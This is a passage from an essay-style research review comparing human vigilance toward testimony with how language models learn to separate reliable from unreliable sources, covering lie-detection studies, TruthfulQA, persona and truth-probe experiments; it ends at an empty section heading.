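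In *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, Nadarevic and Bell (2024) showed 208 people advertising claims with a green badge for true or a red badge for false. One group saw mostly green badges and the other mostly red. Among the claims they recognized, participants in the mostly green group remembered the "true" badge about 62% of the time and the "false" badge about 66% of the time. In the mostly red group, the figures were 61% and 57%. Neither difference was significant, so the study found no evidence that people remember "false" badges less well. But participants had forgotten more than a third of the badges by the end of the experiment, which took about 20 minutes.

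Remembering a badge is similar to remembering who said something, and the statistical model that Nadarevic and Bell used was originally a model of source memory. If people forget the source faster than the claim, a claim they rightly discounted may seem more credible a month later. Psychologists call this a sleeper effect. Tests taken within minutes can't measure its size over weeks.

Repetition weakens vigilance, because people tend to judge a statement as truer when they have met it before. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people take this ease as a sign of truth. Antes and colleagues describe an experiment in which Reber and Schwarz made some statements easier to process without repeating them, by changing only the contrast between the letters and the background. Participants judged easily legible statements true more often than chance, whether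 or not they were true, but judged hard-to-read statements true only at chance. Taking ease as a sign of truth is reasonable if the statements people meet again are usually true. People can also unlearn this. When Unkelbach made most of the easily legible statements false, participants became more likely to judge the hard-to-read ones true.

Labelling some claims can mislead people about unlabelled ones. In a study by Pennycook and colleagues that Antes and colleagues cite, a "False" stamp on some headlines made readers more sceptical of them, but also made unstamped false headlines seem more accurate.

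### Can people tell when someone is lying?

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), the largest summary of research on lie detection, combined 206 documents covering 24,483 judges. In a typical experiment, people watch or listen to strangers and decide who is telling the truth. Half of the statements are lies, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time. They correctly identified 61% of truths but only 47% of lies.

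The likelihood ratio from the previous section shows roughly how little this helps. Honest speakers seemed honest to 61% of judges, and liars seemed honest to 53%. A hearer who starts out 50% confident that a speaker is honest should therefore become only 53.5% confident if the speaker seems honest. *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011) reports that individuals barely differ in their ability to detect lies, so there is no group of experts to turn to. Lies are hard to detect partly because lying leaves few traces. Researchers have examined 158 possible behavioural cues, and most had no connection with deception, while most of the others had only a weak one.

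Bond and DePaulo included only studies in which people judged strangers after a brief encounter, without training or special aids. These judges lacked most of what a vigilant hearer would use, such as a speaker's record, what she stands to gain, and what other people know about her. Judges do much better when they have some of this information. In *Overlooking the Obvious*, Bond, Howard and colleagues (2013) gave speakers an incentive that predicted whether they would lie, and judges who knew about the incentive distinguished lies from truths almost perfectly. The experimenters had designed the incentive to be revealing, and real motives are seldom so clear. But the result shows that people can be good at working out who has a reason to lie even when they can't detect a lie from the speaker's face.

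Judges also lean toward belief. In Bond and DePaulo's figures, they judged 57% of statements honest when only half were. The communication researcher Timothy Levine makes this tendency central to his truth-default theory. In this theory, people normally presume that others are honest and don't consider the alternative until something prompts them to, such as an obvious motive to lie or a contradiction. People may therefore be less suspicious in everyday life than in lie-detection experiments, where the instructions themselves raise the possibility of lying. Levine's claim is weaker than Spinoza's, because it concerns what people presume about speakers and doesn't require them to believe every sentence they understand.

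The presumption of honesty works well when most people are honest. Suppose 90% of statements are truthful. A judge with the average hit rates would be right about 60% of the time (0.9 × 61% + 0.1 × 47%), while someone who believed everything would be right 90% of the time. This is a good argument for trusting people, but not blindly, because it treats all mistakes as equally bad. Believing one fraudulent investment adviser can do more harm than doubting a hundred honest neighbours. The default also seems to depend on the setting. Street and Kingstone cite evidence that police officers tend to judge that suspects are lying.

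### Do hearers need reasons to trust?

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a hearer is entitled to believe testimony without evidence that the speaker is reliable. John Locke thought that other people's opinions "make us not one jot the more knowing", even when they happen to be true. Reductionists such as Elizabeth Fricker think testimony can give a hearer knowledge, but only if beliefs she got from perception or inference, and not from testimony, justify her in accepting it.

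Anti-reductionists hold that trust in testimony needs no such support. In 1764, Thomas Reid argued that God gave people a disposition to tell the truth and a matching disposition to believe what others tell them. Tony Coady defends a modern version of this view. One argument for it is that the existence of a common language is a reason to think testimony is mostly true. A child can learn what "rain" means only if the people around her mostly use the word when it is raining, and words could not have kept their shared meanings if most statements were false. Tyler Burge compares testimony to memory. Memory preserves what a person has learned and language passes it to others, so a hearer may accept what she is told "unless there are stronger reasons not to do so".

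The argument from language shows only that people must tell the truth often enough for words to keep their meanings. They could do that while lying regularly about money or their own conduct. Burge makes an exception for cases where the hearer has reasons for doubt, but only a hearer who is already somewhat vigilant will notice those reasons.

The evidence on lie detection is a problem for reductionism. How sincere a speaker seems would almost never give a hearer enough justification to believe him. Her justification would have to come from the plausibility of the claim and from what she knows about the speaker's interests and record, and people have learned much of that from others. Sperber and colleagues point out that the dispute mixes a normative question, about when testimony gives knowledge, with a descriptive one, about how people actually treat it. The experiments directly address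 only the descriptive question. Sperber and colleagues also mention a middle position, which Fricker takes in her later work, that people's actual habits include some vigilance and are probably reasonable, and so offer some guide to what the norm should be.

### Honest speakers or vigilant hearers?

Kourken Michaelian argues in *The Evolution of Testimony* (2013) that communication is reliable mainly because speakers mostly tell the truth, much as Reid supposed. Drawing on research into animal signals and people's poor ability to spot lies, he concludes that vigilance does little to explain why communication has remained stable over evolutionary time.

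Sperber replies that speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant. A low rate of lying doesn't show whether he is right, just as a low rate of theft in a shop doesn't show whether customers are honest or deterred by the cameras. Vigilance can also work after the fact, because a speaker who expects hearers to discover a lie later has a reason to be truthful now. The 54% figure doesn't measure how often people discover lies later.

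One way to decide between them would be to remove the consequences of lying and see whether people stay honest. Players in Watson and Morgan's game gave less honest advice when they were competing. This shows that honesty depends partly on what speakers have to gain, which is a problem for any view on which people are simply disposed to tell the truth. But it doesn't show that fear of detection keeps them honest the rest of the time. Habit, affection and the convenience of telling the truth probably account for some of that honesty, and Michaelian's view requires only that they account for most of it.

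### A fair human standard

Most people would have little to go on if they were given a fluent falsehood on an unfamiliar subject with no clue to the author's motives, so a language model that accepts the same text has not failed at something people can do. A fairer test would give the model the kinds of evidence that help people, such as a known incentive, a poor track record or a conflict with established facts, and measure whether the source then affects its response.

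When a model answers long after training, its answers are more comparable to what a reader still believes after she has put a page away than to her judgement while reading it. People forget where claims came from, so using her judgement while reading would make human vigilance look better by comparison than it should.

A high proportion of true beliefs is not by itself evidence of vigilance. If Michaelian is even partly right, people owe many of their true beliefs to the honesty of those around them. A model could likewise answer most questions correctly just because most of the relevant text it trained on was accurate. Vigilance shows only where sources disagree or mislead, and humans set a modest standard in those cases. Their trust responds to competence and honesty when they have evidence of them, but they often miss or forget that evidence.

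## What does the training objective reward when sources disagree?

When two sources disagree, a vigilant hearer has to decide which to believe, while the pretraining objective rewards a model for predicting both. The model does best by working out from the text so far what kind of source is probably writing, then predicting what that source would say next. This takes some of the same skills as vigilance, but it doesn't require a view about which source is right.

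### The best prediction is an average over sources

Suppose that, among all the documents that begin in a certain way, the next word is "safe" in a proportion $p$ of them and "unsafe" in the rest. If a model gives "safe" a probability of $q$, its average loss is

$$-p\log_2 q-(1-p)\log_2(1-q).$$

With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits, and a fifty-fifty guess between two words has a loss of one bit. The loss is lowest when the model's probability $q$ equals the frequency $p$ in the data. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same holds for any number of possible tokens, at every position in a text, and for any type of network.

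Now suppose that the documents come from several sources, such as health agencies and conspiracy websites. The frequency that the model has to match is then an average over the sources:

$$P(\text{next}\mid\text{context})=\sum_s P(s\mid\text{context})\,P(\text{next}\mid s,\text{context}).$$

Here $P(s\mid\text{context})$ is the probability that source $s$ wrote the text so far, and $P(\text{next}\mid s,\text{context})$ is the probability that this source would write a given word next. By Bayes' rule, a source gets more weight if it is common in the training data and if it would be likely to write the text so far.

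In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) use the same formula but replace the source with a hidden "concept", such as the usual layout of a Wikipedia biography. They prove that if the concepts are different enough, the right one comes to dominate the average as the model sees more examples. Riechers and colleagues suggest that as a model reads further into a text, it can narrow down the text's language, then its genre, its author and the author's attitude. In one experiment, they trained networks on artificial text that repeatedly used either "Mr. Dursley" or "Mr. Wonka". The trained network's predictions of the name were uncertain at first, but after the name had appeared once, it confidently predicted the same one.

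The formula describes the best possible predictions, not how a network arrives at them. It also holds for any way of dividing the documents into sources. A model could therefore make excellent predictions without anything inside it that corresponds to "health agency" or "conspiracy website".

### A worked example

Suppose every document about a certain drug calls it either "safe" or "unsafe". Reliable sources write 60% of the documents and say "safe" 95% of the time. Unreliable sources write the rest and say "safe" 10% of the time. A model that ignores the source should give "safe" a probability of 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.61.

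Suppose also that 90% of reliable documents have a formal style, but 20% of unreliable ones do. Out of 100 documents, 54 are then formal and reliable, and 8 are formal and unreliable. After formal text, the probability that the source is reliable is 54/62, or 0.87, so "safe" should get a probability of 0.87 × 0.95 + 0.13 × 0.10 = 0.84. After informal text, the source is reliable with probability 6/38, or 0.16, so "safe" should get 0.23.

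| What the model uses | Probability of "safe" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the source | 0.61 | 0.96 bits |
| The style | 0.84 if formal, 0.23 if informal | 0.69 bits |
| The source itself | 0.95 if reliable, 0.10 if unreliable | 0.36 bits |

Using the style gives the model a little under half the benefit of being told the source. Further clues would increase that benefit. For example, if the document also had a list of references, and such lists were an independent clue with the same frequencies as formal style, the probability of "safe" would rise to 0.92.

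Style is useful only if reliable and unreliable writers have different styles. If unreliable writers also wrote formally 90% of the time, the best prediction after formal text would return to 0.61. The inventors of bixonimania used the format of a scientific paper, so a model that relied on format alone would have classed them as reliable.

### Who says what, and who is right

These calculations don't depend on which sources are reliable. Suppose the drug turns out to be dangerous, so that the writers of 60% of the documents are usually wrong about it and the others are usually right. Every number in the table stays the same, because the model lowers its loss by predicting what each source says, whether or not that source is correct.

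Sticking to the truth can even raise the loss. Suppose the drug really is safe, so a model gives "safe" a probability of 0.99 in every document. Its average loss would be 2.60 bits, far worse than the 0.96 bits for ignoring the source, because the next word isn't "safe" in 39% of documents.

A hearer instead wants to know how likely the drug is to be safe given that a formal document says so. To apply the likelihood ratio used earlier for credit card advice, she has to compare how often such sources call safe drugs safe with how often they call dangerous drugs safe. She can't get both rates from the documents about this one drug, since it is either safe or dangerous. She needs the sources' record on other drugs, and some way to find out whether those drugs are safe.

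A model in pretraining gets this kind of evidence only from more text, but knowing the truth can still help it predict. Marks and colleagues point out that to predict a worked solution to 347 × 28, a model has to know how to multiply. Most people who write out the solution get 9,716, so a model that can multiply will predict their answers better. This benefit depends on the writers being accurate. If they all made the same mistake, the model would predict their answers best by repeating it.

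Truth also helps if writers who get one thing wrong tend to get other things wrong. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, calculate how much. In their simplest case, each document makes two claims. With probability $\rho$ both are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that has memorized the correct answers can check the first claim and use the result to predict the second. When there are very many possible wrong answers, this saves

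$$H_2(\rho)=-\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits on the second claim. That is a full bit if half of the documents are false, but only 0.08 bits if 1% are.

To test whether falsehoods cluster, Ravfogel and colleagues used a collection of news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event happened. About 2.1% of the events were marked as certainly false. If an article contained one such event, the chance that another event in it was also false was about 4.3%, which is twice the base rate but still low. An event marked as false also isn't necessarily a reporter's mistake, because the reporter may have correctly said that it didn't happen.

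In their calculation, the "true" answer is just the one that appears most often in the training data. If the majority were mistaken, a model would save as many bits by tracking whether a document agrees with it. The objective can therefore reward a model for separating truth from falsehood, but only where the difference helps to predict text. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that the difference often does help, because truthful writers resemble one another in other ways.

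### How close do networks come to the best prediction?

Nobody can calculate the best prediction for ordinary language, because that would require a complete list of the sources and what each would say. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, avoided this problem by generating artificial sequences from sources they invented. They trained small transformers, the type of network used in large language models, on these sequences. They then compared the transformers with an ideal predictor that knew what kinds of sources there were but not which one had produced a given sequence.

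In the simplest case, each source was a coin with a fixed bias. One network was trained only on coins that came up heads 20% or 80% of the time, and another was trained on coins of every bias. When Feder and Urbanke tested both on the 20% and 80% coins, the first network's total loss over 256 flips was 2.293 bits lower. The difference between the corresponding ideal predictors was 2.290 bits. The first network had evidently learned which sources to expect, as well as how to recognize them.

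In a harder test, each sequence came from one of three families of sources, and the network had to infer which. After four tokens, the loss of the larger networks was within about 0.005 bits of the ideal predictor's. These are tiny models and the sources are few and neatly defined, so the results show that ordinary training can produce this behaviour, but not that it does so for every kind of writer on the internet.

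The ideal predictor can also be wrong. Riechers and colleagues trained networks on coins with several different biases and then showed them a fair one. The networks' predictions got worse at first, because the first few flips made the coin look biased. A source that changes is even harder to predict. Feder and Urbanke trained networks on sources that always stayed the same, then changed the source after 256 tokens without signaling the change. After 1,024 tokens, the change was still adding 0.350 bits to the network's loss, close to the 0.345 bits predicted for the ideal predictor. A swindler who spends months building up a good record exploits the same assumption in people, that a source will stay the same.

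### Is prediction like comprehension without acceptance?

The mixture formula suggests that pretraining can separate comprehension from acceptance, although this seemed impossible at first. A model can learn to predict "unsafe" from unreliable writers without predicting it from anyone else. It would then have learned what those writers think without adopting their opinion.

Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that language models sometimes infer what a text's author believes and wants, and use these inferences to predict the text. For example, to continue a sentence that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is", a model has to infer what else someone with that opinion would believe. It can do this even if almost nothing in its training data supports the opinion.

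Andreas's main illustration is an encyclopedia written by authors who disagree. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single, unnamed author. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small network to predict them.

Of the articles the network produced, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an O-type author. Each article read as if it had a single author, although the collection as a whole was incoherent. Andreas also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activations, and it identified the author type of new articles with 98% accuracy from the activations at the fifth token. When he started the network in the average state for A-type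 articles, it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time. So the network represented the author, and its output depended on that representation, even though Andreas never had to say whether the A-type or the B-type authors were right.

Real documents are messier, because people quote their opponents, change their minds and write together. But Andreas describes an experiment on real text, in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. The activation of a single unit predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable, and fixing that unit's value controlled whether the network generated positive or negative reviews. Reviewers often contradict one another about the same product, and the network handled this by representing the attitude behind each review.

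In another example, Andreas gave a version of GPT-3 a story about Pat, who watches a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum. When the story said that Pat was a physicist, the model had Pat predict that they would fall at the same rate. When the story said that Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model had Pat predict that the ball would land first, then added that this prediction was incorrect. That looks very much like understanding a belief without sharing it. But this version of GPT-3 had already been post-trained, so the example is weak evidence about what pretraining does alone.

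The comparison with human comprehension holds up fairly well. Andy interpreted Barbara's remark about Joan's money by asking what would make sense from Barbara's point of view, and a good predictor has to do something similar for every author. A predictor can also use an author's dishonesty, just as John could work out what Carol meant only because he suspected her. If a salesman praises every product he is paid to sell, a model that has learned this pattern will predict his next review better than one whose predictions assume he is sincere.

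The comparison with *not accepting* is weaker. Andy can reject Barbara's claim because he has his own opinion about Joan's finances, but the encyclopedia network has no opinion of its own to compare with its authors'. Andreas says that when a model learns from people with incompatible beliefs, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to have a belief about any proposition. On his view, the beliefs belong only to the authors it is imitating. Such a model therefore neither accepts nor rejects the claims of the cranks in its training data.

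### Which voice answers a question?

This defence of prediction is harder to sustain when someone asks the model a question. A user who wants to know whether the drug is safe usually doesn't say whose opinion she is after. The model still has to answer, and any answer will sound like a particular person's opinion.

In the worked example, a model with no clue about the source gives "safe" a probability of 0.61. If the software always picks the most probable word, the output will always be "safe". If it picks words at random according to their probabilities, the output will be "unsafe" 39% of the time. If reliable sources had written only 40% of the documents instead of 60%, the probability of "safe" would drop to 0.44, and always picking the most probable word would produce "unsafe", although the drug and the evidence about it would be the same. Joshi and colleagues call this the "classic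 view" of language models, in which they repeat the most frequent claim whether or not it is true.

In practice, a question usually contains clues about the kind of source it appears in. Suppose the phrase "what they aren't telling you about this drug" appears in 5% of reliable documents and 50% of unreliable ones. After that phrase, the probability that the source is reliable falls to 0.13, and the probability of "safe" falls to 0.21. A worried user who phrases her question this way would probably get the conspiracy theorist's answer, even from a model that predicts perfectly.

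So the objection is right about models that have only been pretrained. But it doesn't help the user much that the model was only imitating someone, because she treats the claims in its answers as the ones it has accepted.

Developers deal with this in post-training. According to Marks and colleagues, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They cite Lu and colleagues, who found a direction in models' activations that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters. The same direction exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional human characters. This supports the idea that developers select a persona the model already has, though Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account explains.

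Imitating a careful writer helps a model most when careful writers in the training data disagree with careless ones. If every page about the hoax disease bixonimania presented it as real, a model might predict that a conscientious doctor would do the same. It would avoid the error only if it predicted that she would say she had never heard of the disease, or would find the claim implausible given what else doctors know.

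### TruthfulQA and the imitation of common errors

The best-known test of this problem is *TruthfulQA*, from 2021, when many models had not been through post-training. Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a popular misconception, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. They expected models to produce "imitative falsehoods", false answers that are likely in the training data. Getting better at prediction should improve a model's multiplication, but it might make the model repeat superstitions more often.

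Lin and colleagues found that larger GPT-3 models gave a smaller share of true answers, and even the largest scored far below the one human participant, who scored 94%. On a question about breaking a mirror, the smallest model's answer was that mirrors reflect light, while the largest model's answer was seven years of bad luck.

| GPT-3 size (parameters) | True answers | True and informative answers |
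|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 18.2% |

The right-hand column shows a different pattern. Lin and colleagues counted an answer as true if it contained nothing false, so "no comment" was a true answer. Small models often gave vague or irrelevant answers, and the share of answers that were both true and informative was slightly lower for the smallest model than for the largest. Larger models gave definite answers more often, and on these questions those answers usually repeated a myth.

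The choice of questions also put the largest model at a disadvantage, since Lin and colleagues had discarded many that it consistently got right. But they found the same decline in another family of models, GPT-Neo/J, which they hadn't used to choose questions. And when they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. The decline was therefore probably due to the misconceptions, not the form of the questions. *Inverse Scaling (2023)* later classed the result as "unwanted imitation".

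Lin and colleagues also varied the prompt. The largest GPT-3 gave 58.1% true answers with a "helpful" prompt, which presented the answers as the careful work of a Professor Smith, and 12.5% with a "harmful" prompt full of conspiracy theories. Neither prompt contained the answers to the test questions. Andreas takes this as evidence that models can distinguish true answers from false ones and will give more true ones when imitating someone who wants to inform. But answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18.2% with the default prompt to 21.4% with the helpful one, so nearly all of the improvement in truthfulness came from answers that avoided the question.

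The finding that larger models are less truthful has not held for newer models. Lin and colleagues added results for newer models, including some with post-training or more carefully filtered data, and the largest sizes began to improve again. Anthropic's model improved with size only when it had a built-in prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless. Without the prompt, it still became less truthful as it got larger. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (January 2025), Evans, Chua and Lin reported that larger models seemed to do better even without post-training, though they were unsure whether this also held when models wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a list. Post-trained models still did much better than models of similar general ability without post-training.

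Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, compared 63 models without post-training from 16 families. In most families, TruthfulQA scores fell with size among the small models and rose among the large ones. The turning point ranged from 0.12 billion to 7 billion parameters, depending on the family, and two families trained on carefully selected data showed no decline. GPT-3 was still getting worse at 175 billion parameters, so size alone can't explain the change. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) adds that larger models needed fewer training examples to correct their false answers, although this advantage shrank considerably when the target depended on each model's initial number of errors.

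The reversal is compatible with the mixture formula, which implies that better predictors will more closely match whatever usually follows a given context, not that they will produce more falsehoods. The web contains many pages that debunk myths about mirrors and knuckle-cracking, and a strong model may associate TruthfulQA questions with those pages. It would then give the debunker's answer because that is the likely continuation, which is also why GPT-3 gave the superstitious one.

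Scores on the multiple-choice versions are also hard to interpret. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that simple rules could reach 79.6% on the original version without seeing the questions. Evans and colleagues responded with a version that offers one true and one false answer. They found that models' scores on the two versions were closely related, which suggests that models had not been relying on such rules. But the new version has a similar flaw. According to *Judging by the Cover* (2026), a classifier using only features such as length, hedging and negation identifies true answers 68.9% of the time, also without seeing the questions. A quarter of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones, so a model could do fairly well just by imitating a speaker who often uses negation.

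## Do models learn to tell truthful writers from untruthful ones?

Distinguishing health agencies from conspiracy websites helps a model predict text, because they write different things about vaccines. But the model could learn this one subject at a time, without treating a reliable health agency and a reliable history textbook as alike in any way. People generalize across subjects, so someone who catches a stranger lying about his job will probably doubt his war stories too. To do something similar, a model would have to represent truthfulness as a trait that writers carry from one subject to another.

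### The persona hypothesis

Joshi and colleagues suggest that models learn to recognize truthful writers because those writers resemble one another. The BBC and the New York Times agree about vaccines and both write formally, so they belong to the same "persona", a cluster of writers whose texts share features. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) instead uses "persona" to mean a single speaker's traits, values and style, which persist from one document to the next. Andreas argued that models infer what an author believes, and *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) treats Joshi and colleagues' hypothesis as an extension of that argument to truthfulness.

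The hypothesis is that models infer from the context whether a truthful or an untruthful persona is writing and continue the text to match, and that they can do this only if truthful writers in the training data have features in common. Joshi and colleagues count a text as truthful if it agrees with facts that most experts on the subject accept. Since nobody is an expert on everything, a model needs some way to connect writers who are right about different things, such as a doctor and an astronomer.

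To test the first part, Joshi and colleagues gave Alpaca, a post-trained model, TruthfulQA's questions about popular misconceptions. They trained a linear probe on Alpaca's activations as it processed each question, before it produced any of the answer, to predict whether the answer would be truthful. The probe reached an F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, of about 65%. It did no better than guessing when given activations from the instruction that came before every question, and improved as Alpaca processed more of the question.

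The activations contain some information about whether Alpaca will answer truthfully, but that information may not concern a persona. Some questions are harder for Alpaca than others, whichever persona is answering. Joshi and colleagues checked whether the probe was just recognizing topics that Alpaca knew poorly, and found that it still beat guessing within five of the six largest categories. They think the probe probably detected the style of the question or a false assumption in it.

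Their other test was finetuning, or further training on a small dataset. They finetuned Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the remaining 164, which asked about unrelated facts. They also tried finetuning on false answers, and on ordinary questions from two other datasets, TriviaQA and MS MARCO, to check whether any practice at answering questions would help. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers after finetuning.

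| Finetuning data | TruthfulQA (automatic judge) | TruthfulQA (human judges) | Separate misconceptions test (human judges) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 32% | 54% |
| True answers | 74% | 58% | 59% |
| False answers | 10% | 7% | 31% |
| TriviaQA | 24% | 15% | 45% |
| MS MARCO | 38% | 21% | 49% |

Joshi and colleagues conclude that finetuning made Alpaca adopt a truthful persona that it could already represent. Alpaca can't have improved by learning the relevant facts, because learning that blood type doesn't affect personality gives a model no information about the climate. Finetuning on 20% of the questions also worked as well as finetuning on 80%, which supports their conclusion.

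Part of the gain may have come simply from Alpaca learning to contradict the question, since true answers on TruthfulQA often begin with a negation. Learning that would not take many examples either. On the separate test of 83 questions from another benchmark, true answers raised truthfulness by only five percentage points, well within the margin of error, while false answers lowered it by 23 points. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a model can be moved into a generally untruthful persona than into a generally truthful one.

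Because Alpaca was already post-trained, these results also can't show that its personas came from pretraining. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, 2026) looked for personas in copies of OLMo-3-7B saved at different points in its pretraining. They had each copy continue stories about a character with some trait, such as a man who wants to harm people, and about a character with the opposite trait. They took the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of story as a direction for the trait, then tested it by adding it to the model's activations and checking whether new text showed the trait more strongly.

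Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and directions from early copies of the model still worked on the finished, post-trained assistant. This is good evidence that pretraining produces personas and that post-training keeps them. But the four traits studied were evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humour, and they developed at very different rates. Evil reached its full effect early, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. It would be risky to infer from these traits when, or whether, a truthful persona appears.

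### An experiment with invented arithmetic

To find out whether truthful writers must have something in common, Joshi and colleagues built a controlled training set of equations with invented operators. Each operator had a true and a false meaning. For instance, an operator's true meaning might be addition, so that applying it to 3 and 2 gives 5, and its false meaning might be subtraction, which gives 1. Every equation started with a tag for its writer. A writer who was truthful about an operator used its true meaning at least 80% of the time, and one who was untruthful about it did so at most 20% of the time.

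In the main test, Joshi and colleagues trained small transformers on equations from seven writers, A to G. In the training data, A, B and C used all four operators, but D, E, F and G used only three. The researchers then measured what the networks predicted when D, E, F or G used the remaining operator.

The networks extended a writer's truthfulness to a new operator only when some writers in the training data were truthful about every operator. In one version of the data, A and B were truthful about every operator and C was untruthful about every operator. The networks then predicted that G, who had been truthful about three operators, would be truthful about the fourth, and that D, who had been untruthful about three, would be untruthful about the fourth. In the other version, A, B and C were each truthful about just two operators, with little overlap between them. The training data still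 included the true meaning of every operator, but the networks now tended to predict that G would be untruthful about the fourth, because the writer who most resembled G was untruthful about it.

Joshi and colleagues, though, chose at random which meaning of each operator to call true, and the networks never saw those choices. The networks learned that writers fall into two groups, and that a writer's group on three operators predicts that writer's group on the fourth. Nothing in the data marks either group as the truthful one. Real text might, since true answers may be easier or harder to predict than false ones, but Joshi and colleagues made the two meanings equally easy to compute. They also labelled each example with its writer, whereas a model trained on internet text usually has to infer who is writing from the text itself.

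Another result bears on whether a model can comprehend a claim without accepting it. Just before a network answered for writer G, a linear probe could read the truthful answer from its activations 100% of the time and the untruthful answer 79% of the time. Control probes, which looked for the answer to an unrelated operation, succeeded only 46% and 24% of the time. The pattern was similar for the untruthful writer D. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the networks compute both answers and then output the one that suits the writer. If large models do the same, finetuning could quickly make them more truthful, because it would only have to change which answer they output.

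### The truth co-occurrence hypothesis

The tags in the arithmetic experiment identified the writer. Ravfogel and colleagues ask whether a model could distinguish truthful writers from untruthful ones without tags or differences in style, using only the truth of what a writer has said so far. Their truth co-occurrence hypothesis is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If so, a model can use a writer's claim that the moon landing was a hoax to better predict what the writer will say about the shape of the Earth.

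They study this with sequences of four tokens, written $x\,y\,x'\,y'$. The tokens $x$ and $x'$ are subjects, such as "the capital of France" and "Churchill's nationality", and $y$ and $y'$ are attributes, such as "Paris" and "British". These are the two-claim documents described earlier, in which both attributes are correct with probability $\rho$ and otherwise both are chosen at random from a set of $N$ attributes.

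Suppose that a network has memorized the correct attribute for every subject. If it also knows whether the sequence is a true one, it can predict $y'$ perfectly in true sequences and has to guess among $N$ options in false ones, so its average loss on that token is

$$(1-\rho)\log_2 N.$$

If the network doesn't know, its best prediction gives the correct attribute a probability of $\rho + (1-\rho)/N$ and divides the rest evenly among the others. With $\rho = 0.99$ and 512 attributes, the loss is 0.170 bits for a network that doesn't know and 0.090 bits for one that does, so knowing reduces the loss by 0.080 bits. As $N$ grows, this reduction approaches the entropy $H_2(\rho)$ given earlier.

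Even the small benefit at $\rho = 0.99$ was enough for a model to learn to separate true sequences from false ones. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on such sequences, and it memorized the correct attributes within about 1,000 training batches. At that point it predicted the correct attribute whether or not the first claim was true. Its activations began to separate true sequences from false ones only after about 7,500 batches. At about the same time, it became less confident of the correct attribute after a false claim. The separation took longer to appear when false sequences were rarer. It still appeared when one in a thousand sequences was false, but not when all of them were true.

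Ravfogel and colleagues worked out how this happens in a simplified version of the network. The network adds together contributions from the subject and its attribute. These partly cancel if the attribute is the one the network has memorized. If the attribute is wrong, they don't cancel, and the resulting vector of activations is longer. The network then rescales every vector to the same length, a standard step in transformers. The correct answer to the next question makes up a larger share of the vector after a true claim than after a false one, so it is stronger after rescaling and the prediction is more confident. A linear probe can separate true sequences from false ones only after the rescaling.

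This is similar to how a hearer checks a stranger's remark against what she already knows to decide how far to trust his next one. It also has the same weakness, because if most writers share an error, the network will treat the few who are right as unreliable.

Ravfogel and colleagues then looked for similar behaviour in a real model, Llama-3-8B. They had it complete sentences about which language a person speaks, after two other such sentences that were either both true or both false. The correct language was 4.55 times less probable after the false sentences than after the true ones. They also subtracted the model's average activations for false statements from its average activations for true ones, and added the result to its activations as it completed the sentences. This tended to raise the probability of the correct language, even after false sentences.

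The hypothesis predicts this drop in probability, but the drop could have another cause. Language models are good at continuing patterns, and two sentences that each name the wrong language for a person form a pattern. The model could continue it without having learned that careless writers make many kinds of mistakes. A stronger test would use false statements about one subject, such as history, and measure their effect on the model's predictions about another, such as chemistry.

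### Do falsehoods cluster in real text?

Both hypotheses assume that a writer who gets one thing wrong is more likely than average to get other things wrong. Ravfogel and colleagues support this with the figures on news articles described earlier, in which one event marked as certainly false made a second about twice as likely. But the annotation scheme confirms that, as suspected earlier, such events need not be errors.

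The annotations come from *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), which added them to *MAVEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020), a collection of 4,480 Wikipedia documents rather than news articles. More importantly, Li and colleagues asked annotators to judge each event from the text alone. Annotators also had to mark the words that showed that an event had not happened, such as "did not" or "prevent". In one example, a driver braked but "was unable to stop in time".

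The figures therefore show only that some articles report more non-events than others, as an article about a failed rescue presumably would. Annotators label an event as merely possible if it comes from the subjective account of someone in the article, such as an armed group's claim about its own motives. But Ravfogel and colleagues kept only the events labelled as certain, so they left out the claims most relevant to their hypothesis.

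Falsehoods may well cluster by writer. Conspiracy websites, for example, probably have a higher concentration of errors than an encyclopedia. To measure this clustering, researchers would have to check claims against outside evidence and count how often the errors come from the same writers. The amount of clustering also matters, because it determines how much a model gains by tracking a writer's reliability.

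### What do truth probes detect?

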